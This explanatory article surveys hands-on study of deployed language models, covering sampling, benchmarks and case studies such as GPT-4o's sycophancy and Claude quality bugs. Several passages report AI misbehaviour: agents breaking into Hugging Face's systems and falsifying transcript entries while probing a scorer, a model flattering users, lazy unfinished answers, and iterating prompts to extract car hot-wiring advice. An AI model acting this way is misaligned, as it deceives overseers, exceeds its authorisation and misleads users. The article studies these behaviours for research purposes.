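# Hands-on study of deployed language models: who does it, who avoids it, and the norms for doing it well

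## What is hands-on study of a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This produces a base model, which can continue a recipe from its opening lines but may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Further training turns it into the assistant that people use in products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A deployed model is one that people outside the developer can use through an app, through a paid programming interface (an API), or by downloading the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

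Hands-on study means learning about a deployed language model by interacting with it and reading its outputs closely, in order to understand the model and not only to get work done. Someone sends a prompt, reads the response, guesses why the model produced it, and sends another prompt to test the guess. This requires no access to the weights and, at its simplest, no programming. It does require some understanding of what lies between the prompt and the response, because much of what looks like the model's character comes from there.

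### From question to answer

A model's prompt is all the text it receives, and the user's message is only part of it. In most products, the developer puts a system prompt before the message, a block of standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see. In spring 2026, OpenAI published the instructions for its coding agent, Codex. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reported that they barred the model, GPT-5.5, from talking about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the user's request plainly called for it. A user who noticed the lack of animals and drew a conclusion about GPT-5.5 would have mistaken the effect of OpenAI's instruction for a trait of the model.

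The context window is the most text that a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the system prompt, any documents, and the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies. Chatting does not change the weights, so nothing carries over from one exchange to the next except what the software puts back into the window. In the fortieth turn of a conversation, the model is therefore responding to all forty turns, so asking the same question in a fresh chat gives it a different prompt. This software is part of the harness, which also supplies tools and instructions. The same weights can behave quite differently in a chat app and in a harness that lets the model run commands on a computer.

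A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one by a weighted random draw, which is called sampling. Once two answers differ by a token, they can end up very different, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which should make every answer to a given prompt the same.

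A model set to temperature zero doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Morph, a software vendor, retells that work in an article of the same title and gives the figures for one test. At temperature zero, 1,000 identical requests for information about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The main cause, quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), is the varying load on the server. A provider processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers up. Because computers round as they go, the order affects the last digits, which determine the model's choice when two tokens are almost tied. When the arithmetic was rewritten so that batch size made no difference,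 all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips matter too, especially for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so give an early rounding difference more room to grow.

A single answer is one of many that the model could have given. The developer can also replace the model behind a product's name, edit the system prompt, or filter what goes into and comes out of the model without telling anyone. Someone using a chat app is therefore studying the model, system prompt and filters together. Using the API removes some of what surrounds the model, since the researcher writes her own instructions, and running downloaded weights on her own machine removes nearly all of it.

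### Benchmarks, internals and everyday use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic calls the scoring rule a grader, the complete record of an attempt (including tool calls and intermediate steps) a transcript, and the final state the outcome. The transcript may not match the outcome. For example, a transcript may end with a message that a flight has been booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Benchmarks make it possible to compare dozens of models on thousands of tasks, which can't be done by chatting with them. But someone has to think of the questions beforehand, and a score doesn't show why a model succeeded or failed.

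Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, tells of an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra who had a test on which a newer model did much better than an older one. He was about to send the result to the company's research team, but first he looked at the transcripts. The newer model tended to add a clause to its database queries that limits how many rows come back, which happened to avoid a fault in the test harness. After he repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. Arize has a commercial interest in telling this story, but it is plausible. It also shows that benchmarking and hands-on study overlap, since closely reading the transcripts of a benchmark run is a large part of hands-on study.

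Interpretability research examines a model's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to each token. Researchers call access to these internals white-box access, and access to only inputs and outputs black-box access. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes interpretability techniques as inspired by neuroscience. It quotes the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg, who compares the builders of language models to a gardener who has watered and weeded a tomato plant and still has no idea how it works.

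The seahorse emoji offers a small example of explaining a model's behavior from its internals. In September 2025, as *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* recounts, GPT-5, Claude and other models were confidently affirming that there is a seahorse emoji. The standard set has none, though Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) reported that an early one had been found. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a set of questions for scoring other models on the point, grew out of one user's post about ChatGPT. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation of the mechanism. To output an emoji, the model builds up an internal vector, a long list of numbers, that resembles the vector for that emoji's token. For this request it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but the final step, which converts vectors into tokens, has no such token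 to match. This mechanism isn't visible in a chat, but nobody would have looked for it without the chats. The finding may not hold for later models. When Opper, another vendor, put the question to GPT-5.4 and four other models, all five answered no.

Researchers disagree about how far interpretability can get without careful work on behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods that match internal patterns to everyday psychological categories are too fragile on their own, and that researchers should tie them to demanding tests of behaviour in many settings.

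Hands-on study of a language model is different from having opinions about it, which people can do without ever using it, and from using it to get work done. Use is the activity most easily confused with study, because the two look alike to an observer. A lawyer who drafts fifty contracts with a model will learn something about it, such as which clauses it gets wrong, but her attention is on the contracts. She stops when a draft is good enough, corrects the errors and forgets them, and may never try the model on anything else. Someone studying the model continues after getting a good answer. She asks again to see whether it was luck, changes one word, tries a subject where she expects the model to fail, and keeps a record.

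### Where the idea comes from

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued early and explicitly for hands-on study in *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022). He wrote that people sometimes describe interpretability as neuroscience for models, and that psychology is another way to find out how human minds work. He wanted more people to do the equivalent of psychology, and offered to fund some of them.

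He listed four main activities. The first is spending a lot of time with models, writing with their help and learning their quirks and the gaps in their knowledge. The second is running small, specific experiments, ideally on models of several sizes, such as checking whether a model correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is" or gives the right population for San Francisco. The third is looking for proxies, shallow cues that a model may rely on instead of a passage's meaning. The investigator finds them by changing a text bit by bit and watching which changes affect the model's predictions. The fourth is looking for adversarial inputs, fairly natural-looking text on which a model does something very strange.

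Shlegeris expected this to help the people who study internals. He was then working on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and found it much easier to investigate a model when he already had a behaviour to explain. He also thought that people who knew a model well could find the inputs that lead it to misbehave, so that developers could train against them, though he wouldn't have wanted to rely on that alone. One commenter proposed that investigators test their skill by predicting what share of a model's answers to a prompt will have a certain property, then drawing a large number of answers and counting. Shlegeris thought this reasonable but wanted simpler facts, such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name when the name is 100 tokens back instead of 50. Answering that requires measurement, so hands-on study in his sense includes experiments, provided they take little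 effort and follow from what the investigator has just seen.

In 2023, alignment researchers who took up the comparison under the label "LLM psychology" added a distinction between controlled experiments and field study, drawn from research on animals. Pavlov and Skinner put animals in controlled settings and tested one hypothesis at a time. Jane Goodall lived among chimpanzees and recorded what they did, and so discovered that they use tools, which no one had designed an experiment to test. Field study captures far more behavior but controls far less, and critics faulted Goodall for seeing the animals through her own preconceptions. The researchers argued that each method should inform the other, and that language models make this unusually easy. An investigator who sees something odd can save the exact text that led up to it and run it again with one phrase changed, which is impossible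 with a chimpanzee.

Suppose an investigator wants to know when a chat model will give advice that its training should prevent, such as how to hot-wire a car. She tries prompts until one works, then varies it by moving the scene from a remote road to a town, making the speaker calmer, and cutting the length. After an hour she may suspect that the prompt works mainly because the emergency seems realistic. A proper experiment is worth designing only once she has a suspicion like this to test. The same researchers warned against borrowing tests made for people. Scientists long believed that humans were uniquely good at recognising faces, because they had tested other primates mostly on human faces. A personality questionnaire may mislead in a similar way when given to a language model, since the same model can take on a different character under a different prompt.

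By 2026 the field half of hands-on study had its own name, "LLM naturalism." Larissa Schiavo, who defends the practice, uses the term to mean naturalistic observation, a non-experimental, largely qualitative method in which the observer watches the subject in its natural environment and takes notes. Mark Carrigan quotes her at length in *Naturalism in the study of LLMs* and wants any account of how models behave in the world to include such observation. "Good naturalists do not just collect anecdotes and call it a day," Schiavo writes; they notice recurring patterns, name them, and pass the questions on to people who build controlled evaluations or interpretability tools. She thinks observation matters more now that there is evidence of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is probably being tested and may behave differently as a result.

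It is hard to say what counts as a natural environment for a chat model. Goodall could watch chimpanzees without interacting with them, but a chat model does nothing until someone writes to it, and what it does next depends on what they wrote. Carrigan considers this a much worse version of the participant-observer problem, because the model keeps adapting to the person it is talking to. Reading records of other people's conversations would come closer to Schiavo's definition than holding one's own. In practice, people already use the name for more active methods. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist*, for example, describes asking a model what would make a conversation feel safe and then acting on the answer.

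Academics have their own versions of hands-on study. The "machine behaviour" programme, which Rahwan and colleagues launched in 2019, studies AI systems through their observable responses to structured stimuli. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which presents software for such experiments, reports that researchers often leave out details of how they ran theirs. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) propose giving models behavioural experiments modelled on human psychology, to learn about patterns of reasoning that performance scores don't capture. Both approaches lean towards controlled experiments. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) cautions that many psychological tasks carry cultural assumptions that don't transfer to machines, and that the test items may already be in the training data. It recommends combining future behavioural experiments with work on models' internals.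 Linguistically minded researchers have "LLM-ology", which Trott supports in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, provided that people do it rigorously. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) makes the boldest claim for informal study, which is that prompting, despite its low standing as science, has revealed capabilities nobody knew to look for, while interpretability has so far largely confirmed hypotheses that researchers already had.

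### An example: the goblins

Suppose that in late 2025 someone asks ChatGPT why her program runs slowly, and the answer mentions a little goblin in the code. The next day she asks about an unrelated subject, and that answer mentions a gremlin.

An ordinary benchmark will not detect this habit, because the advice about the program is correct and gets full marks despite the goblin. To measure the habit, someone would have to write a few hundred fixed prompts, collect several answers to each from each model, and count the creature words, with a person checking that the frogs in a biology answer aren't counted. That would give a rate for every model and show whether the newer ones are worse. But someone would have to read the models' answers first to know which words to count.

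An interpretability study would need the model's weights, which OpenAI does not release for GPT-5.1, so an outside team would have to find an open model with a similar verbal habit. The team could record the activations just before the word "goblin" and compare them with those before ordinary nouns in similar sentences. If they found a pattern that differed, they could suppress it and see whether the model stopped mentioning goblins, and whether it also lost the rest of its jokey tone. This might show how the model produces the habit, but wouldn't by itself show where the habit came from.

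The hands-on investigator opens a new chat with any memory feature off and asks her question again, several times. Then she changes one thing at a time: the topic, the tone of her message, whether she asks for plain prose, and ChatGPT's personality setting. She reads the sentences around each mention of a creature and notices that nearly all the creatures are metaphors. She writes down her guess that goblins appear when the writing is playful, and her prediction that a more playful personality setting will produce more of them.

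According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and staff looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. No failing evaluation had revealed the increase. Some months and models later, the company found that a personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else.

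The cause was a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The habit then spread, and during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. Anyone with the app could have found the link to the personality by switching it on and off, but only OpenAI could inspect the reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, which is why the instructions for Codex include the line about pigeons.

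## What has direct interaction shown that other methods missed?

The goblins are a single, fairly harmless case. To judge whether other methods regularly miss things that talking to models reveals, we need more cases, including some where people thought they noticed something that wasn't there. For each case, we also need to know who noticed the behaviour, how people checked it, and whether the tests of the time would have caught it anyway.

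### Early discoveries through prompting

Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples of a task into the prompt. If a base model receives "cheese, fromage; bread, pain; apple," it will probably continue with "pomme", even though nobody trained it specifically to translate. According to *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, this ability was a side effect of making models larger that nobody had predicted. Researchers had already found something similar with GPT-2, which would summarize an article if they added "TL;DR" to the end.

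Chain-of-thought prompting came from the same kind of tinkering. In 2022 Wei and colleagues prompted models to write out their reasoning steps, and the models' answers improved. Kojima and colleagues then reduced the method to one instruction, "Let's think step by step." Developers later trained models to reason this way, which produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

Tests of reasoning existed at the time, but a tester who gave the model only the bare question would have recorded a failure and concluded that the model lacked the ability. Someone found the right prompt by interacting with the model, and ordinary benchmarks could then confirm how much it helped. The discoverers reasoned that the model would imitate people who show their working. That explanation has held up less well than the discovery itself, because later work found that models can also benefit from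 extra computation without reasoning in words.

In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an exploratory study of an early version of GPT-4. When prompted, the model wrote stories with messages hidden in the first letters of the lines and a small 3D game from scratch, neither of which standard benchmarks test. A demonstration like this is good evidence that a model can do something at least once, but it doesn't show how far the ability extends.

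McCoy and colleagues took up that question in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024). They reasoned that if the training goal of predicting text shapes everything a model does, the model should do better on versions of a task that are common in its training text than on rarer versions that are no harder. One of their tests used the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu"; with a shift of 12, it becomes "omf". Anyone who can follow the rule for one shift can follow it for any other. The model coped with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the common ones on the internet, but did drastically worse on the rest. It could also decode a cipher that it had trouble encoding. It struggled with other simple tasks too, such as counting words and reversing a list.

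McCoy and colleagues also worked by prompting, so both findings came from direct interaction. They had a theory that predicted where the model would fail, and they varied only the cipher's shift, which should have made no difference. A benchmark of ciphers that people post online would have missed the weakness, because it would have contained mostly shifts that the model could handle. The two papers are compatible, since GPT-4 could do surprising things while some of its abilities were patchier than a good demonstration suggested. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, are now several generations old, and the results are weak evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

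### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company relied instead on its metrics, which looked good, and rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company runs before releasing a model update. Automated evaluations cover maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results for the sycophantic update generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, so a model that agreed too readily with a troubled user was unlikely to fail them. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users,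 and their ratings and usage, compared with those of other users, suggested that they liked it.

OpenAI's model designers, who know the product well, also spent time talking to each new model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model, which it has since said was the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, feedback from users and other early signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

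The A/B test was misleading here because people tend to like flattery while they are receiving it, so a test that measures how much they like the answers will record flattery as an improvement. The update had also made user approval part of training, by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

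OpenAI's launch process included no evaluation that measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A suitable test would probably have caught the fault, and OpenAI later said it was adding one. Unlike the existing evaluations, the testers could react to something nobody had asked them to look for.

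It is harder to say how much credit the testers deserve. They felt uneasy but had no specific finding, and OpenAI described their unease only after the update had failed. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel that a model is slightly off when nothing is wrong. If that happens with every release, a rule that such feelings should stop a launch would stop every launch. But a short delay does little harm compared with a bad update to a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI has in effect accepted this second argument by committing to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the A/B test looks good.

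### Worse answers from Claude

In early August 2025, some Claude users began to report that its answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model, and denies that the company ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

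The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a much longer context window. The second gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared, so an answer in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code could have an obvious syntax error. The third came from a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips, and sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. This bug was frustrating to track down because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, depending on unrelated conditions such as whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

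Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks missed the problem users were describing. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A grader that checks only whether the final program works will miss a mistake the model corrected along the way, but a person reading along will see it. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so the staff best able to diagnose the fault often couldn't see an example of it.

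The complaints also had weaknesses as evidence. Routing was "sticky": once a wrong server had handled someone's request, it would probably handle that person's follow-up messages too. Some people therefore had repeated problems while others, using the same model in the same week, saw nothing unusual, and each group had reason to doubt the other. Nobody could have worked out from the complaints that there were three bugs, or how many people they affected. Those figures came from Anthropic's own records. The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After Anthropic changed how it spread traffic between servers, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

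User reports became useful again once the engineers knew what to look for. After first seeing the compiler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, they noticed complaints about an older model, Opus 3, that were consistent with the same bug, and undid the change there as well. They could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too as a precaution.

A similar episode followed in Claude Code in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traced the problems to three causes, none of them in the model's weights.

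- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The evaluations had therefore measured the loss, and what the company misjudged was whether its customers would accept it. It reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, Anthropic shipped a feature that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it went on deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive.
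- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Only when staff removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations did one of these show a drop of 3%.

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code themselves, but their use did not reveal the problems at first either. Many of them were running a version for testing new features instead of the one customers had. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning also hid the memory bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. Even experts who use a product heavily can miss its problems, particularly when their version differs from the one other people have.

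The company credits the fixes to people who used its feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. People who report problems this way are starting to study the tool as well as use it. An engineer can start investigating from a report that Claude forgets its plan when someone resumes a session after lunch, and does so again on a second attempt, but can do very little with a complaint that the tool is unusable. The complaints were also specific to Claude Code, though many people naturally assumed they were about Claude in general. The API was unaffected, so a researcher who tested the same models there in March would have found nothing wrong.

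### Reading records for motive

Close reading can also help to explain why a system did something. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from Redwood Research and the evaluation organisation METR, examined about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. However, about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes.

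### Did GPT-4 grow lazy in winter?

In late 2023, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4 had started giving shorter answers and sometimes explained how to do a task instead of doing it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, tried it himself and thought they might be right, though he called his testing anecdotal. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, the company said that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that any change was unintentional. It added that a change might affect only some prompts, which makes such problems hard to detect.

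If the model had not changed, something else must have. One obvious candidate was the date, which ChatGPT's system prompt includes. People write less and put off work in December, and a model trained on their writing might have learned to do the same. This became known as the winter break hypothesis.

Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, used the API to test whether the date in the system prompt affected the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. He gave the model the same programming task repeatedly, with one system prompt that put the date in May and another that put it in December, and collected 477 answers for each. Lynch reported an average length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. He compared the averages with a t-test, which implied that a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in four million tries if the date made no difference.

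Other people could not confirm it. van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reports that Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers do not follow the bell curve a t-test assumes. He found no difference when he used a test suited to such data. A t-test is usually reliable on uneven data when each group has several hundred members, so his failure to find a difference is more damaging than his objection to the t-test. Some other users also had trouble reproducing the result. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought it possible that text written in December is less detailed, but thought the effect small enough to be chance.

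The experiment has a further problem, which nobody could have seen clearly at the time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine newer models on standard benchmarks and changed only the date in the system prompt, using every date in 2024. Between a model's best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on maths problems. These figures exaggerate the effect of a typical date change because they compare the extremes of a whole year. On one general-knowledge benchmark, moving the date from June 26 to June 27 put a different model in first place. No season produced better scores, however. The typical correlation between date and accuracy over the year was 0.02, which is close to zero, and a date that helped one model was as likely as not to hurt another. When they reworded the system prompt instead,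 one model's scores varied by about the same amount.

Lynch's gap could therefore have been real and still have had nothing to do with winter, because he compared only two system prompts, and almost any two prompts may give somewhat different results. A test of the seasonal idea would need many dates from each season and more than one task. The later experiments measured accuracy rather than length and used different models, so they don't settle what happened in 2023, but they do remove the reason for attributing a difference between two dates to the season.

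Even at face value, the effect was too small to explain the complaints. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* put it at 5% and described the hypothesis as not proven. Few people would notice an answer that was 5% shorter, and users were complaining that the model told them to finish the job themselves.

The complaint held up better than the theory. In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced an updated GPT-4 Turbo that, as CIO Dive quoted the company, was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had introduced only the previous November, may simply have been more inclined than its predecessor to leave work unfinished. If so, users had noticed a real problem but misidentified its cause.

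A better way to detect such a change already existed. Earlier in 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, including Zaharia, had tracked the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over three months and found substantial changes, some for the worse. Comparing answers over time in the same way could have shown whether GPT-4 had become lazier that autumn, but only if someone had saved its answers in September.

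### Finding a behaviour and estimating how common it is

Direct interaction was most useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to test for, such as the goblins and the flattery. A person reading an answer can notice a fault without having defined it beforehand, and can often provide an example that lets someone else reproduce it.

The published cases make the method look more reliable than it is, though. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of complaints that proved justified, but a company has little reason to publish one about a complaint that proved unfounded. In both of its cases, Anthropic struggled at first to distinguish the reports from ordinary feedback. This implies that users complain steadily in normal weeks, and presumably many of those complaints don't reflect a fault in the model. We can't calculate from these cases how often users are right when they think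 a model has got worse.

Interaction is also a poor guide to how common a behaviour is. The first of the Claude bugs initially affected 0.8% of requests. If it had struck requests at random, then of a thousand people who each sent 50 requests, about 330 would have encountered it at least once. If one in ten of those had complained publicly, a forum would have had about 33 reports of a failing model, even though more than 99% of requests had been routed correctly. In fact, the sticky routing concentrated the failures on fewer people, who encountered them repeatedly and were probably angrier. Someone reading the forum could not have told either situation from a much wider breakdown.

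The investigator's own conversations also mislead her because she chooses prompts that she expects to bring the behaviour out. If half of her chats contain a goblin, the reason may be that her questions were playful, so a rate has to come from prompts she did not pick for the purpose. The same arithmetic applies to good results. Two thirds of the people in the example would have seen 50 properly routed requests in a row, so an afternoon without trouble is weak evidence that a model has no fault.

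## How does conversation with a model mislead, and how can it be made into evidence?

An investigator can also cause the behaviour she is looking for by her choice of prompts. Animal researchers learned this from a horse called Clever Hans, who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and could apparently tell the time. An investigation found that Hans was reading the facial expressions and body language of whoever asked the question, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk on what the study of animal minds can teach people who study AI. His owner wasn't cheating, and by all accounts believed the horse's abilities were real.

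### Leading the model

A language model has more cues to follow than Hans did, because the questioner's expectations reach it in words. Developers also train it to please people. The question "Do you resent being shut down?" suggests an answer, and so does the tone of the messages before it. Janus, a couple who write under one name and spend many hours with models, told Asterisk that someone with a narrative about the model will put it into everything they write, and that "this will infect the model." People who think models are conscious may get answers that sound conscious, people who think they are simplistic may get simplistic answers, and both may feel vindicated.

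Automating the conversation doesn't by itself make it better evidence. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, converses with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts. Early auditors asked leading questions, and some kept pressuring the model until it showed the behavior they were testing for. In one set of tests, Anthropic wanted to know whether a model that found wrongdoing in a company's files would report it unasked. When the model only mentioned the problem and waited for instructions, the auditor would ask something like "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the test measured whether the model would act on a hint.

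An investigator can check whether she is leading a model by also leading it in the opposite direction. If it agrees that it resents being shut down, and in a fresh chat agrees just as readily that it doesn't mind, she has learned mainly that it agrees with people. She can also ask a colleague who doesn't know her hypothesis to write the questions, so that their wording doesn't hint at the answer she expects.

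In the comments on *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist*, a 2026 post by Anna Salamon, one reader compares such conversations to attempts to teach gorillas sign language, which in the reader's view involved a lot of leading and didn't replicate. A list of an ape's signs would look the same whether or not its trainer had just made the same ones, so the record has to include the trainer's half of the exchange. A record of a chat likewise has to include the human's half, which is easy to crop out of a screenshot.

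### Adaptation over a long conversation

Even fairly neutral questions have a cumulative effect. If the investigator spends more time on a model's introspective answers than on its dull ones, the conversation will become more introspective. Her questions also change in response to what she reads. Carrigan calls this "radical recursivity". He doesn't think it's a reason to stop observing models in real settings, but researchers need a way to work through it.

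Salamon's post describes several attempts, in private windows, to take Claude Opus 4.6 through Focusing, an exercise in attending to vague inner feelings. The session that seemed to her by far the deepest was the one where she asked what would make the context feel safe, then answered the model's questions about who she was and who might see its responses. She compares the change to a person relaxing. But her answers also told the model, at some length, what kind of conversation she was hoping for, and a model only matching her tone would probably have changed in the same way. To separate the two explanations, she could open another session with equally long and friendly messages about her garden, and ask someone else to judge which session went deeper.

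She can also go back to the point where something changed and continue from there ten times, with a different next message each time. Petri's auditors have a tool for this, which lets them roll back a conversation and try another approach after a refusal. Starting fresh chats is simpler, but it would miss any behaviour that appears only after forty turns.

### Striking answers and the wording of the prompt

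Suppose a model gives a particular eerie answer once in 500 tries. If 10,000 people ask the question, about 20 will get that answer, and theirs are the screenshots that will circulate. One person can produce the same effect by regenerating an answer until a good one appears. Animal research has a similar problem. Asterisk points out that scientists tend to study animals they already expect to do interesting things, and that few people share a video of a salmon failing to recognise itself in a mirror. The remedy is to decide how many answers to collect before collecting any, and to report them all.

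A result can also depend on details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Changing only the date in a system prompt can alter a model's test scores, as the winter break episode showed. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work on mathematical reasoning in which the ranking of the leading models changed with the random seed, the prompt format and even the hardware. Someone who has tried only one wording can't tell whether a result is general to the model or specific to that wording.

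A poorly worded prompt can also make a model look less capable than it is. Researchers once believed that gibbons couldn't use tools, because gibbons ignored tools laid on the ground in front of them. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are so adapted to swinging that they have trouble picking things up off a floor. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. An investigator who concludes from one failed prompt that a model can't do something may be making the same mistake.

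### Reading a mind into the text

In the 1960s, people readily attributed human intentions to ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to imitate a psychoanalyst. Researchers still call this tendency the ELIZA effect. Investigators can reduce this risk by treating a psychological description as a hypothesis and saying what observation would count against it. Banning psychological language altogether makes complex behaviour easy to miss, as happened in animal science. After the excesses of the nineteenth century, when one naturalist described scorpions attempting suicide, the behaviourists stopped talking about mental states and studied rats pressing levers. Their experiments were rigorous but tested such simple behaviour that they had little chance of revealing anything more complicated. Many scientists called Jane Goodall sentimental, but she was right that chimpanzees make tools.

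Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, avoided language models for several years, then spent two months experimenting with them. She let instances of Claude and of a small Qwen model on her laptop write short stories, and noticed the same emotional note in all of them. A character has skills that their surroundings have no use for, pays close attention to those surroundings, and half longs for a life that would fit better, without expecting to find one. In some of the stories, another being briefly acknowledges the character near the end. The stories reminded Salamon of the situation of language models and convinced her that there is "somebody home" inside them, though she doesn't mean consciousness. She compares it to a healthy old tree, which puts out leaves and branches in ways that make sense given its circumstances and gradually develops its own character.

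She concedes that the models may write this story because it is the most common kind, though it doesn't remind her of many human stories. According to her footnotes, she had earlier given the models custom prompts that made them more willing to push back, and had asked them to do many hours of introspective exercises. This suggests another explanation, since a model whose context is full of text about its own preferences and discomforts could easily go on to write about a frustrated character. She did find the same note in a Claude story that someone else had prompted, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but that is one story, and she read it already knowing what to look for.

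It also isn't clear how much the stories could show. If "somebody home" means only that a system responds coherently to its circumstances, many people would agree that language models do this without reading any of their fiction. If it means more, wistful characters are weak evidence, because training on human stories could produce them too. A quirk in training can also spread a theme through much of what a model writes, as happened with the goblins.

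The reader who brought up the gorillas thought Salamon's claims were plausible and probably important, and agreed that some knowledge of models comes only from talking to them as if someone might be there. But the reader feared that people who immerse themselves "in a very 'going native' / Jane Goodall kinda way" end up with "subtly warped" judgement about how interesting and meaningful the outputs are. The reader had little evidence for this, and put the sample size at 1.5.

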